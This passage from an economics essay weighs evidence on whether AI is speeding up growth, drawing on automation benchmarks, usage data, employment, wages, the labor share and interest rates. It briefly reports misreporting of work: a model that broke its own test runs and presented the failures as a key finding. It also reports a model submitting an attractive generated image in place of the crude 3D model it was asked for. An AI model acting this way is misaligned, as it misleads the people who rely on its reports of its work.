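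The rise in productivity growth should also be largest in the industries where people do the largest share of their work with AI. It should follow adoption within each industry and appear in industries that buy AI as well as those that sell it. If productivity growth rose as much in retail and construction, which use AI less, as in finance and professional services, something other than AI would probably be responsible.

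The gain would then have to remain after several annual revisions, since a single update took 0.8 percentage points off corporate productivity growth in 2025. A recession would be the hardest test, because when sales fall, firms usually keep more staff than they need and use their equipment less, which lowers measured productivity. If adjusted TFP kept growing at 2 percent through a recession, with the heaviest users of AI still ahead of the rest, high utilization and an investment boom could no longer explain the gain.

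## Whether AI replaces tasks or assists workers

A moderate acceleration in growth may take a decade to show up in national productivity figures. Evidence about particular tasks and jobs arrives sooner, from tests of AI on paid work, records of how people use it, and employment data. Most of this evidence is about work that AI could do or helps people do, rather than work it has taken over.

### Exposure, assistance and automation

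A task is exposed to AI if AI could greatly shorten it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. AI assists with a task when a person still does it, but faster or better. AI automates a task when AI does the work from start to finish and the person does something else. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* divides a nurse's job into tasks that AI leaves unchanged, assists with, automates or creates. Several growth forecasts use exposure ratings, but these ratings cannot predict how a job's tasks will divide among these groups.

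In Acemoglu's formula, assistance and automation raise productivity equally if they cut costs by the same amount. But automation can eventually save more. If a person still has to spend a tenth of the old time on each piece of work, output per hour can rise at most tenfold, however many AI systems a company runs. Only removing the person from the work entirely lifts that limit, so the case for explosive growth depends on full automation.

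Automating one of a worker's tasks need not reduce demand for the worker. Suppose a radiologist spends 20 minutes on each scan, ten reading the images and ten discussing them with other doctors. If AI takes over the reading, each radiologist can handle twice as many scans. If hospitals then order three times as many scans as before, they would need 50 percent more radiologists, and pay would rise too because training takes years. They would need a quarter fewer radiologists if they ordered only 50 percent more scans.

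Lower prices alone would probably not triple the number of scans. If the radiologist's time is a quarter of the cost of a scan, automating half of that time cuts the cost by at most an eighth. A large increase is more likely where a shortage of radiologists has kept patients waiting. The number of US radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training them, but an aging population also needs more scans, so this growth does not show that AI raised demand.

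### Tests on whole pieces of paid work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100 percent meant it could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65 percent.

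Of the results, 65 percent are counted as failures because Epoch would have rejected them or sent them back. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of its test runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

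These results slightly understate what AI can do, because Epoch removed a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable charts on most first tries. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, AI will continue to fail the remaining ones however much it improves.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with the one a paid professional produced, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate rose from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent (38 projects) in less than a year. With 240 projects, the typical random error is about 2.4 points, so chance cannot explain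 the rise. Claude Fable 5 achieved the 15.8 percent rate, and Fable 5.2 has since come out, so today's best rate is probably higher.

On this index, projects that take people longer are not harder for AI. Current models can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Trends in the length of software tasks that AI can complete are therefore a poor guide to when AI will be able to do other remote work.

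The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from the human judges. Judging the work properly requires opening the files in professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

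If only a skilled person can catch such failures, checking limits how much AI saves. Let *p* be the share of AI results that are good enough to use, and let *c* be the time needed to check a result, as a fraction of the time the work takes a person. If someone has to redo every failed project from scratch, then

human time per project = *c* + (1 − *p*)

as a fraction of the old time. Using AI saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*. The table assumes that checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work.

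| Share of AI results good enough to use | Human time per project | Output per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8 percent | 94 percent of the old time | 1.06 times the old level |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 1.7 times |
| 90 percent | 20 percent | 5 times |
| 100 percent | 10 percent | 10 times |

At today's rate the saving is about 6 percent, before subtracting the cost of the AI. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. That estimate of the saving is too low for many uses, because a failed result can still be a useful draft and clients learn which projects to hand over. But the table shows why most of the gain comes late, as AI becomes reliable. Hong and colleagues likewise expect a much larger economic impact once AI meets the human standard on more tasks. Small gains so far are therefore weak evidence against large gains later.

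Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) find in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* that AI is improving gradually across a broad range of work. They used more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, and saw little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. An economy held back by weak links needs such broad progress to grow faster. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding does not extend to the physical work of nurses or electricians.

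For the GDPx benchmark, by contrast, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, chose 206 tasks in fields where the best models are most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and left out industries such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx, although it trails Fable 5.2 in Epoch's test. GDPx should help companies choose a model, but it is a poor guide to economic growth because the tasks that hold back output are probably in the industries it omits. Kan and colleagues also remark that many tasks cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2, so a model that can do a task may still cost too much to use.

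Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained to represent whole digital professions. Giving a freelancer a clear brief and all the files removes a good deal of the work. Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would therefore leave some doubt about whether AI could replace workers in those professions.

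### What people delegate to AI

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classifies samples of conversations with Claude by how the user and Claude divide the work. It counts use as automated if the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, or gives feedback only as needed. It counts use as assisted if the user asks for an explanation, works through a task with Claude, or has Claude review the user's work.

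The share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task rose from 27 percent around the start of 2025 to 39 percent in August, when automated use overtook assisted use for the first time. By November 2025, assisted use led again, 52 percent to 45 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.

This reversal is too small to mean much. Anthropic uses a Claude model to classify the conversations. Automated use was 49 percent with the model used for the August sample, but 45 percent when Appel and colleagues repeated the classification with an older model. Changing the classifier moved the share as much as it moved between August and November.

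Automation is more common among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, making up 77 percent of their use in August 2025. The latest edition of the index, which Anthropic (2026) released in June, adds a survey of users and labels for what each conversation produces. The labels bring the index closer to measuring finished work.

But the index classifies individual conversations, not whole jobs, as automated. A conversation counts as automated even if the user asks Claude for a complete report and then spends an hour correcting it, or if a company's software sends Claude one small step of a process that employees run. The index also doesn't weight conversations by the value of the work.

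A higher automated share is not clearly a sign of more advanced use. Appel and colleagues find that people in countries with little Claude use per person delegate more, even after adjusting for differences in the tasks. Delegation also rose during 2025, which they say could be because models improved or because users learned to work with AI. The first would make workers more likely to lose the delegated tasks, while the second could raise demand and pay for the workers who adapt best.

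*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company with heavier AI use, where by August AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. The sales figures are weak evidence, because booming demand for AI would have made selling easier for any salesperson.

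Employees' attention has become the bottleneck. Even nontechnical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. So even at a company that has rebuilt its work around agents, much of the use is still assistance by the definition above.

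### Employment of young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is replacing people comes from a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. After generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other workers, while there was little effect on older workers or in less exposed fields. The 13 percent is a relative decline, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. For example, if employment in the comparison group grew by 5 percent, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 9 percent.

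Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for the same pattern in Denmark. According to a summary by Karger and colleagues, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers, but no link between it and firms' adoption of generative AI. This is a serious problem for the AI explanation, because firms that replaced beginners with AI should have cut more of these jobs than other firms. Something else, such as a general fall in demand for these workers, may have reduced hiring at both kinds of firm. AI could still have played a part if firms without it lost business to firms with it, or stopped hiring because they expected to adopt it soon.

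Martha Gimbel and colleagues found in 2025 that the mix of US occupations, grouped by exposure to AI, had stayed broadly stable. This is consistent with a large effect on beginners. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only about 0.26 percent.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that firms are adjusting to AI mainly by hiring less. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Anthropic itself has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall labor market effect as small and mixed.

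Freelance work should respond to AI sooner than ordinary employment because clients choose whom to hire for each project. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.3 million contracts from 2021 to early 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients apparently gave more weight to price and less to who did the work.

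AI also creates some freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours on AI-related projects. Both companies benefit from that finding, but it is compatible with Siddiq and Zhang's, because demand can fall in categories of work exposed to AI while clients pay for new kinds.

### Why job losses say little about growth

The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1 percent of US jobs, and a company with weak sales may prefer to blame AI. Even a far larger number would be weak evidence of growth acceleration, because growth depends on how much automation saves, not on how many people it displaces.

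Suppose a call center pays 100 agents a total of $5 million a year. If AI does the same work for $4.75 million, the company saves 5 percent. If AI does it for $500,000, the company saves 90 percent. All 100 agents lose their jobs in both cases. If AI takes over work that accounts for 1.2 percent of GDP, productivity in the whole economy rises by 0.06 percent with the expensive AI and by 1.08 percent with the cheaper one, which is 18 times as much for the same job losses.

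Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the expensive case "so-so" automation. It can even shrink the economy for a time. If the agents stay unemployed, they produce nothing, and the nearly $5 million worth of computing and equipment used to replace them could have produced something else.

Taxes can encourage this kind of automation. Karger and colleagues cite a 2018 argument by Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider that existing tax systems let firms deduct the cost of machines but tax labor. A machine that costs slightly more than a worker before tax can then cost less after tax, so replacing the worker raises the firm's profit but wastes resources.

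Growth can also accelerate without job losses if AI makes workers more productive and demand for their output rises enough. Employment figures become useful once economists can match them with costs. A firm that cuts a tenth of its staff and keeps its output steady has made a real gain if it spends hardly anything on AI, but not if its AI bill matches the wages it saved.

### What wages would reveal

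Wages are more informative than job counts because they reflect which work is scarce. If weak links limit output, pay should rise in the work that AI cannot do. When half of all work becomes free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output quadruples if the displaced workers move into the remaining work and doubles if they cannot. If labor is the only paid input, pay per worker in the remaining work quadruples in both cases. When displaced workers cannot move, they earn nothing, so half as many people share the doubled output.

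If the change takes 15 years and workers cannot move, pay in the remaining work rises by 9.7 percent a year, but total output rises by only 4.7 percent. The bottleneck would therefore be easier to see in the pay of nurses and electricians than in GDP. The table compares output and pay in three cases.

| | Output growth | Pay in work AI can do | Pay in work AI cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes little | Near trend | Near trend | Near trend |
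| AI does much of the work, but weak links bind | Somewhat above trend | Falls behind | Rises fast |
| Machines take over the weak links too | Far above trend | Falls behind | Stops pulling ahead as machines arrive |

If a machine can do the same job as a worker, its price limits the worker's pay, since few customers would pay an electrician more than a robot costs for the same work. A surge in nurses' and electricians' pay would therefore count against the view that AI matters little and support the view that weak links, the essential tasks that are hard to automate, hold back growth.

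The evidence on pay is mixed so far. Karger and colleagues report that wages rose in the exposed occupations where young workers' employment fell, and Davis found in 2026 that wages in highly exposed sectors had not fallen even though employment there had lagged since late 2022. Taken at face value, this suggests AI is not yet making experienced workers in these jobs less valuable. But average pay can also rise because firms hire fewer beginners. A team with five juniors on $60,000 and five seniors on $120,000 earns $90,000 on average. If two juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to $97,500 without anyone getting a raise. To rule this out, economists need to follow the same workers over time or compare people with the same experience.

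Employers also rarely cut pay, so wages may respond late. On Upwork, where prices can change with every contract, Siddiq and Zhang find demand shifting toward cheaper freelancers. Electricians may earn more because companies are building data centers, not because AI has made office work abundant. Broad pay gains in nursing, teaching and repair work would be stronger evidence of abundant office work, because data center construction is less likely to explain them.

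### Counting work finished without people

A skeptic would be most persuaded if AI did a growing share of the economy's tasks from start to finish, at a lower total cost, in many sectors. To measure this, researchers would need a random sample of paid tasks, including physical ones, weighted by the wages people earn for them. They would have to repeat the measurement every year and keep the tasks that AI could already do in the sample. The total cost would have to include the AI, the time people spend checking its work, and redoing the work when it fails. On Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, double-digit growth requires machines to take over roughly 7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

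AI's abilities may already be improving almost that fast in some kinds of work. Suppose projects like those in the Remote Labor Index made up a third of all paid work, and clients gave each project to AI as soon as AI could do it. The 13-point rise in the automation rate would then mean that about 4 percent of all work was automated in less than a year, more than twice the historical pace. Actual use is well behind what AI can do. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, demand for the most exposed freelance work had fallen by only about 7 percent, and some of the lost work may have gone to people using AI.

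A lag of a few years is compatible with fast growth later, but a lasting gap would count against the optimists. If AI matched professionals on most of the index's projects by 2028, but people still had to supervise nearly all of that work in the early 2030s, better models would have failed to remove the need for people to check the work, take responsibility for it or supply unrecorded knowledge. The optimists' case would also be weaker if companies ran many times more agents but output per employee barely rose, or if layoffs spread while the full cost of finished work stayed the same.

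## What a rising capital share would mean

Statisticians already estimate how national income divides between workers and owners of capital, whereas counting the tasks that machines finish without people would take a new kind of survey. If machines take over more tasks, more of each dollar that people spend should pay for machines and less for labor. William Nordhaus, an American economist, made a rising capital share one of his tests for an approaching growth explosion. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, goes further in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) and calls a falling labor share the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents. The US labor share fell to a record low in 2026. But the capital share can stay flat during fast automation, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to machines.

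### Two opposing forces

If AI takes over work that earns people 10 percent of all income, and does it at about the same cost, capital's share of income rises by 10 percentage points. Prakken expects AI to do this on a large scale because AI agents are near-perfect substitutes for some workers and the price of agents is falling quickly. Firms would then switch so much work to AI that their total spending on AI would rise even as each unit got cheaper.

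The opposing force acts on tasks that machines already do. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their money on tasks that get cheaper. In an economy with σ = 0.5 where machines earn 40 percent of income, capital's share falls to 25 percent if machine work becomes 75 percent cheaper relative to human work and machines take over no new tasks. Machines would have to take over a fifth of the remaining human work to bring the share back to 40 percent. Someone who compared only the starting and ending shares would miss both changes.

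Computers are the best real example. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that pays for computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. During the boom, new uses for computers grew faster than their price fell, but afterward the price fell faster than use grew. A rise back above 4.3 percent would be an early sign that computers are being used for new work unusually fast, although a glut of overpriced data centers could temporarily cause the same rise.

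If machines take over each task at the moment they become as cheap as people, Jones and Tonetti's framework implies that the capital share changes each year by about

labor share × [*x* − (1 − σ) × capital share × *g*]

Here *x* is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year, and *g* is the rate at which machine work gets cheaper relative to human work. With σ at 0.3, a capital share of 35 percent and the historical *x* of 1.7 percent, the capital share stays flat if *g* is about 7 percent a year, roughly the rate that the paper's figures for 1950 to 2023 imply. So capital's share of income rose by less than 10 points over those years, although machines took over most of the tasks that people still did in 1950.

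The same formula suggests that double-digit growth would be easier to detect. It would require an *x* of about 7 percent, and the capital share would then stay flat only if machine work got about a quarter cheaper every year relative to human work. AI computing might get cheaper that quickly, but much of the capital stock is buildings, vehicles and other equipment, which will not.

A rising capital share alone is still poor evidence of growth, and more useful automation raises the share less. In the example at the start, AI did the work for about what people had cost, so capital's share rose 10 points and output hardly changed. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the cost, and σ was 0.5, capital's share would rise by only about 6 points, because people would spend less on that work and relatively more on everything else.

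### The US labor share in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the labor share as the percentage of output paid to workers as compensation, including benefits. In nonfarm business it was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It had been 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information. In a November speech, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said the share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

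International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives an even lower figure on a broader measure, with employees' pay at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in producing GDP. The full-year share may fall below half in 2026 for the first time since records began in 1929.

Owners of capital receive only part of the other half. DiSalvo and York break down each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026 in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a policy institute. Employees got 50.4 cents. After-tax profits, interest and rent came to nearly 17 cents, and depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out capital, to nearly 17 more. Taxes on production and imports came to 7.0 cents, the earnings of self-employed people and business partners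 to 6.7, and corporate income taxes to 2.8. The table shows how labor's share depends on what counts as income and whose income counts as labor's. The 54, 61 and 72 percent figures are calculated from this breakdown.

| Measure, second quarter of 2026 | Labor's share |
|---|---|
| Official nonfarm business series, as first published | 52.8% |
| Employees' pay as a share of all income | 50.4% |
| Leaving out taxes on production and imports | 54% |
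| Leaving out those taxes and counting self-employment income as labor's | 61% |
| Leaving out depreciation and all the taxes above | 68.3% |
| Leaving out homeowners' imputed rent as well | 72% |
| Leaving out depreciation and taxes, and counting self-employment income as labor's | 77.4% |

Import duties matter most for recent changes. They raise the value of output but go to neither workers nor owners, so new tariffs reduce the official labor share even if workers and owners divide the rest as before. Prakken's series for Haver Analytics removes production taxes and shows no decline in the labor share from the release of ChatGPT to the first quarter of 2026. That finding may be out of date. The index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* implies a share of about 54.0 percent in that quarter, so the official share has since fallen by another 1.3 percentage points.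 For production taxes alone to explain this drop, they would have had to rise by about 25 percent in six months, which is implausible.

Inflation is a better explanation. Jared Bernstein, a former adviser to President Biden, notes in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (econjared) that the change in the labor share equals pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that in the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the business sector rose by 3.5 percent, prices by 4.7 percent and productivity by 2.1 percent. Productivity growth was ordinary, but pay did not keep up with prices. Those figures imply that labor's share fell by 3.3 percent, or about 1.8 percentage points. After the September update, the bureau's series for nonfarm business, nearly the same sector, showed a fall of only about 1 percentage point.

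How statisticians divide self-employment income affects the longer trend in the capital share. A consultant's income pays for both work and equipment, and no record separates the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. If employees average $50 an hour and a consultant earns $200,000 from 2,000 hours of work, this method counts $100,000 as labor income and the other $100,000 as capital income, even if the consultant's only equipment is a laptop. DiSalvo and York estimate that the method assigned less than a fifth of self-employment income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today.

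Net measures of the capital share leave out depreciation because it is nobody's income. That is sensible for judging how well workers are doing, but it is a mistake for detecting automation. A company that replaces its call center with AI has to keep buying new chips, and that spending is part of what it pays for machines instead of people. A capital share measured before depreciation, but excluding production taxes, fits the theory better.

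Housing can raise capital's share of income without any new machines. The national accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves and count the imputed rent as capital income. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) finds that rental income grew by 92 percent from early 2015 to early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68 percent. That difference lowers labor's share of all income. The official business series avoids this distortion because it leaves out owner-occupied housing.

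The record low therefore depends partly on definitions. In DiSalvo and York's preferred measure, employees' pay was about 69 percent of net income in the late 1940s and 75 percent in the 1970s, so today's 68.3 percent is close to the late-1940s level. But their measure also shows capital's share rising since 2000, from 17 to 22.6 percent. The largest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

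AI use is also too small to explain much of the latest fall in labor's share. Anthropic's researchers estimated it at 1.4 percent of paid work in mid-2026. If AI had completely replaced people in that work at the same cost, labor's share would have fallen by about 0.7 points since the start of 2024. The official share fell by about 1.2 points in the past year alone.

### Other reasons for the labor share to fall

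Market power can lower the labor share without any automation. Suppose a firm spends $60 of every $100 of sales on wages and $30 on machines, including a normal return to whoever financed them, and keeps $10 as extra profit. The firm could automate some of its work, or keep its methods and raise its prices by 20 percent without losing customers.

| Per $100 of sales | Before | After automation | After the price rise |
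|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $50 | $50 |
| Machines | $30 | $40 | $25 |
| Extra profit | $10 | $10 | $25 |

Labor's share could fall from 60 to 50 percent because of automation or because firms earn extra profit, but only automation increases spending on machines. Economists can separate the two by estimating what firms' capital should cost and treating any income left after paying for labor and capital as extra profit. Simcha Barkai used this method in a 2020 paper and found that labor's share and capital's share, excluding extra profit, had both fallen.

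Recent figures look more like the right-hand column. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while labor costs per unit fell 0.8 percent. Some of the extra profit could still come from AI, if firms have used it to cut costs and competitors have not yet forced them to lower prices. In that case, profits should have risen most at firms that use AI heavily, and should shrink as rivals catch up.

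Long points out that companies retained most of the growth in profits since 2015, and that dividends and interest grew more slowly than wages. This matters little here, because retained profits still belong to shareholders. It also doesn't show whether the profits came from automation or market power, since either could produce them.

Globalization lowers the labor share when firms move labor-intensive work abroad and keep capital-intensive work at home. If this explains a decline, the share should fall most in industries that compete with imports or can buy services from overseas, and purchases from foreign suppliers should rise. If automation is the cause, the share should also fall in hospitals, shops and restaurants, where customers need the work done nearby, and spending should rise on software and equipment rather than on imports.

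A change in the mix of capital can have a similar effect. A building that costs $100, loses 3 percent of its value each year and earns a 5 percent return has to bring in $8 a year. Computer chips that cost $100 and lose 20 percent a year have to bring in $25 to earn the same return. As firms shift toward equipment that loses value faster, capital's share before depreciation rises, even if investors earn the same return and machines do no new tasks. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that software investment grew by 11.1 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, much faster than any other type. If faster depreciation explains the rise in capital's share, the share after depreciation should not rise. But firms may also automate by buying chips, so economists would still need to check whether firms using the new equipment need fewer hours of human work for the same output.

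The labor share can also fall because a few highly profitable firms grow. Suppose labor gets 70 percent of the income at one firm and 40 percent at another. If the second firm grows from 50 to 70 percent of the market, labor's overall share falls from 55 to 49 percent, although neither firm has changed how it works. David Autor and colleagues proposed this "superstar firm" explanation in 2020. Data on individual firms would help distinguish it from automation, which should lower the labor share inside firms after they adopt AI. The two explanations would still overlap if AI is the reason the superstars are growing.

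Unions have also weakened and the population has aged. These explanations are compatible, and most of the decline in the labor share happened before generative AI existed. The inflation explanation will be the quickest to check, because if pay is only lagging behind prices, the labor share should recover within a year or two of inflation settling down.

### A smaller share can mean higher wages

Average pay per hour equals labor's share multiplied by output per hour, so workers can gain from automation that shrinks their share if it raises output enough. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labor's share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises the average wage.

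They fitted their model to US data for 1954 to 2019 and to shorter series for 11 other rich countries. They estimate that the labor share is above the level that would maximize wages in all 12 countries. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share (for example, from 60 to 59.4 percent) would raise wages by 2.4 percent, which requires output per hour to rise by about 3.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth over the period to the falling labor share.

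The theorem is more convincing than the estimate of 2.4, which depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked. That logarithm changes if economists count capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, so it is hard to say what it means to hold other productivity constant while the share changes. The result also assumes competition. Autor and Kausik note that if market power lowers the labor share, wages should fall. The average wage can also rise while the workers whom machines replace suffer large losses.

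Still, rising wages are weak evidence against automation. If output per hour grew by 10 percent in a year while labor's share fell from 65 to 61.6 percent, average hourly pay would still rise by about 4 percent. An economist who waits for wages to fall before believing in growth acceleration could miss it.

### How large and fast a shift would be informative

The labor share has fallen slowly for decades. In the series that Autor and Kausik use, it fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, or about 0.3 points a year. The official business series has fallen by about 0.4 points a year since 2000. Four more years at these rates would lower the labor share by 1 to 2 points, which should not change anyone's mind.

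The next table applies the earlier formula to faster automation. The capital share starts at 35 percent, σ is 0.3, and machine work is assumed to keep getting 7 percent cheaper a year relative to human work.

| Remaining human tasks automated per year | Rise in capital share, first year | Rise over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent (historical pace) | about 0 | about 0 |
| 4 percent (roughly the pace in the computer industry) | 1.5 points | 5 to 6 points |
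| 7 percent (roughly what double-digit growth requires) | 3.4 points | about 12 points |

A rise in the capital share of 5 percentage points or more over four years would be informative, because it would be at least three times the usual pace and much larger than the typical revision. Economists would have to exclude production taxes from the measure and find that payments for machines, rather than extra profit, account for most of the rise. Total factor productivity growth would also have to pick up, to rule out automation that saves little.

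If the past year's decline continued, the official labor share would reach about 49 percent by late 2029, nearly 5 points below its level in late 2025. The slow trend could not easily explain a drop that large, though high inflation or growing market power could. A flat share through 2029 would be moderate evidence against double-digit growth but much weaker evidence against an acceleration to 3 or 4 percent, because the effects of slightly faster automation and slightly faster falls in the cost of machines could easily offset each other.

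## What investment and interest rates reveal about expectations

The capital share describes income that people have already earned. Interest rates and investment also depend on what people expect, so they could move years before productivity does. They are only evidence of what investors believe, which can be wrong. Still, bond yields should interest economists who distrust AI companies' forecasts, because most bond investors don't sell AI products.

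### How expected growth affects interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. The real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, then has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. The Ramsey relation, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, expresses this as

real interest rate = *ρ* + *g*/*ψ*

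Here *ρ* is impatience, the return people would want even if they expected no growth, *g* is expected annual growth in consumption per person, and *ψ* measures how willing people are to shift consumption over time. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *ψ* is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the real interest rate from 3 to 11 percent. If *ψ* is 0.5 instead, the real rate rises from 5 to 21 percent.

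Few investors would be certain of such growth. The table shows the real yield on a ten-year bond if investors assign some probability to ten years of 10 percent growth and otherwise expect 2 percent.

| Probability of 10 percent growth | Real yield, *ψ* = 1 | Real yield, *ψ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 percent | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| 20 percent | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| 50 percent | 6.2% | 10.1% |
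| 100 percent | 11.0% | 21.0% |

A small probability of fast growth has a modest effect on yields because a bond's payment is worth most to investors if growth turns out slow and they need the money. The yields in the table are higher than real yields have usually been, so the formula is a better guide to changes in yields than to their levels.

The risk of human extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. An extinction risk of 5 percent a year would add about 5 percentage points. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, therefore argued that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds should be high if investors expected advanced AI soon, whether they thought it would bring explosive growth or catastrophe. Because those rates were low, they concluded that either such AI was unlikely for decades or investors were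 badly underestimating it.

A follow-up paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), tested the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster GDP growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. This evidence is useful, but it all comes from ordinary variation in growth. The four-country comparison also has fewer independent observations than its charts appear to show, because the periods overlap.

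### Why rates could stay low anyway

A trader who foresees explosive growth can borrow at today's long-term rates and profit when rates rise. But rates may take years to rise, and losses in the meantime could force the trader to abandon the position. A few well-informed traders could therefore barely move yields in such a huge market. On this view, low rates show only that most investors are not convinced explosive growth is coming.

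Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth can take different forms. Extra money is worth less to someone who can already buy plenty of the same goods. But it might be worth more if AI created new things to buy, such as extra years of healthy life, and people might then save more.

The most serious objection is that interest rates depend on who gets the gains. If AI enriches a small group of shareholders while most savers expect stagnant wages, those savers will want safe bonds, which pushes yields down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper that models different kinds of households and finds that the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. Unequal gains can also raise rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation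 Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that if each household's control over AI labor depended on its wealth when the technology arrived, rates would rise substantially beforehand.

A large rise in real rates would therefore be better evidence of expected acceleration than low rates are against it.

### Real rates in late 2026

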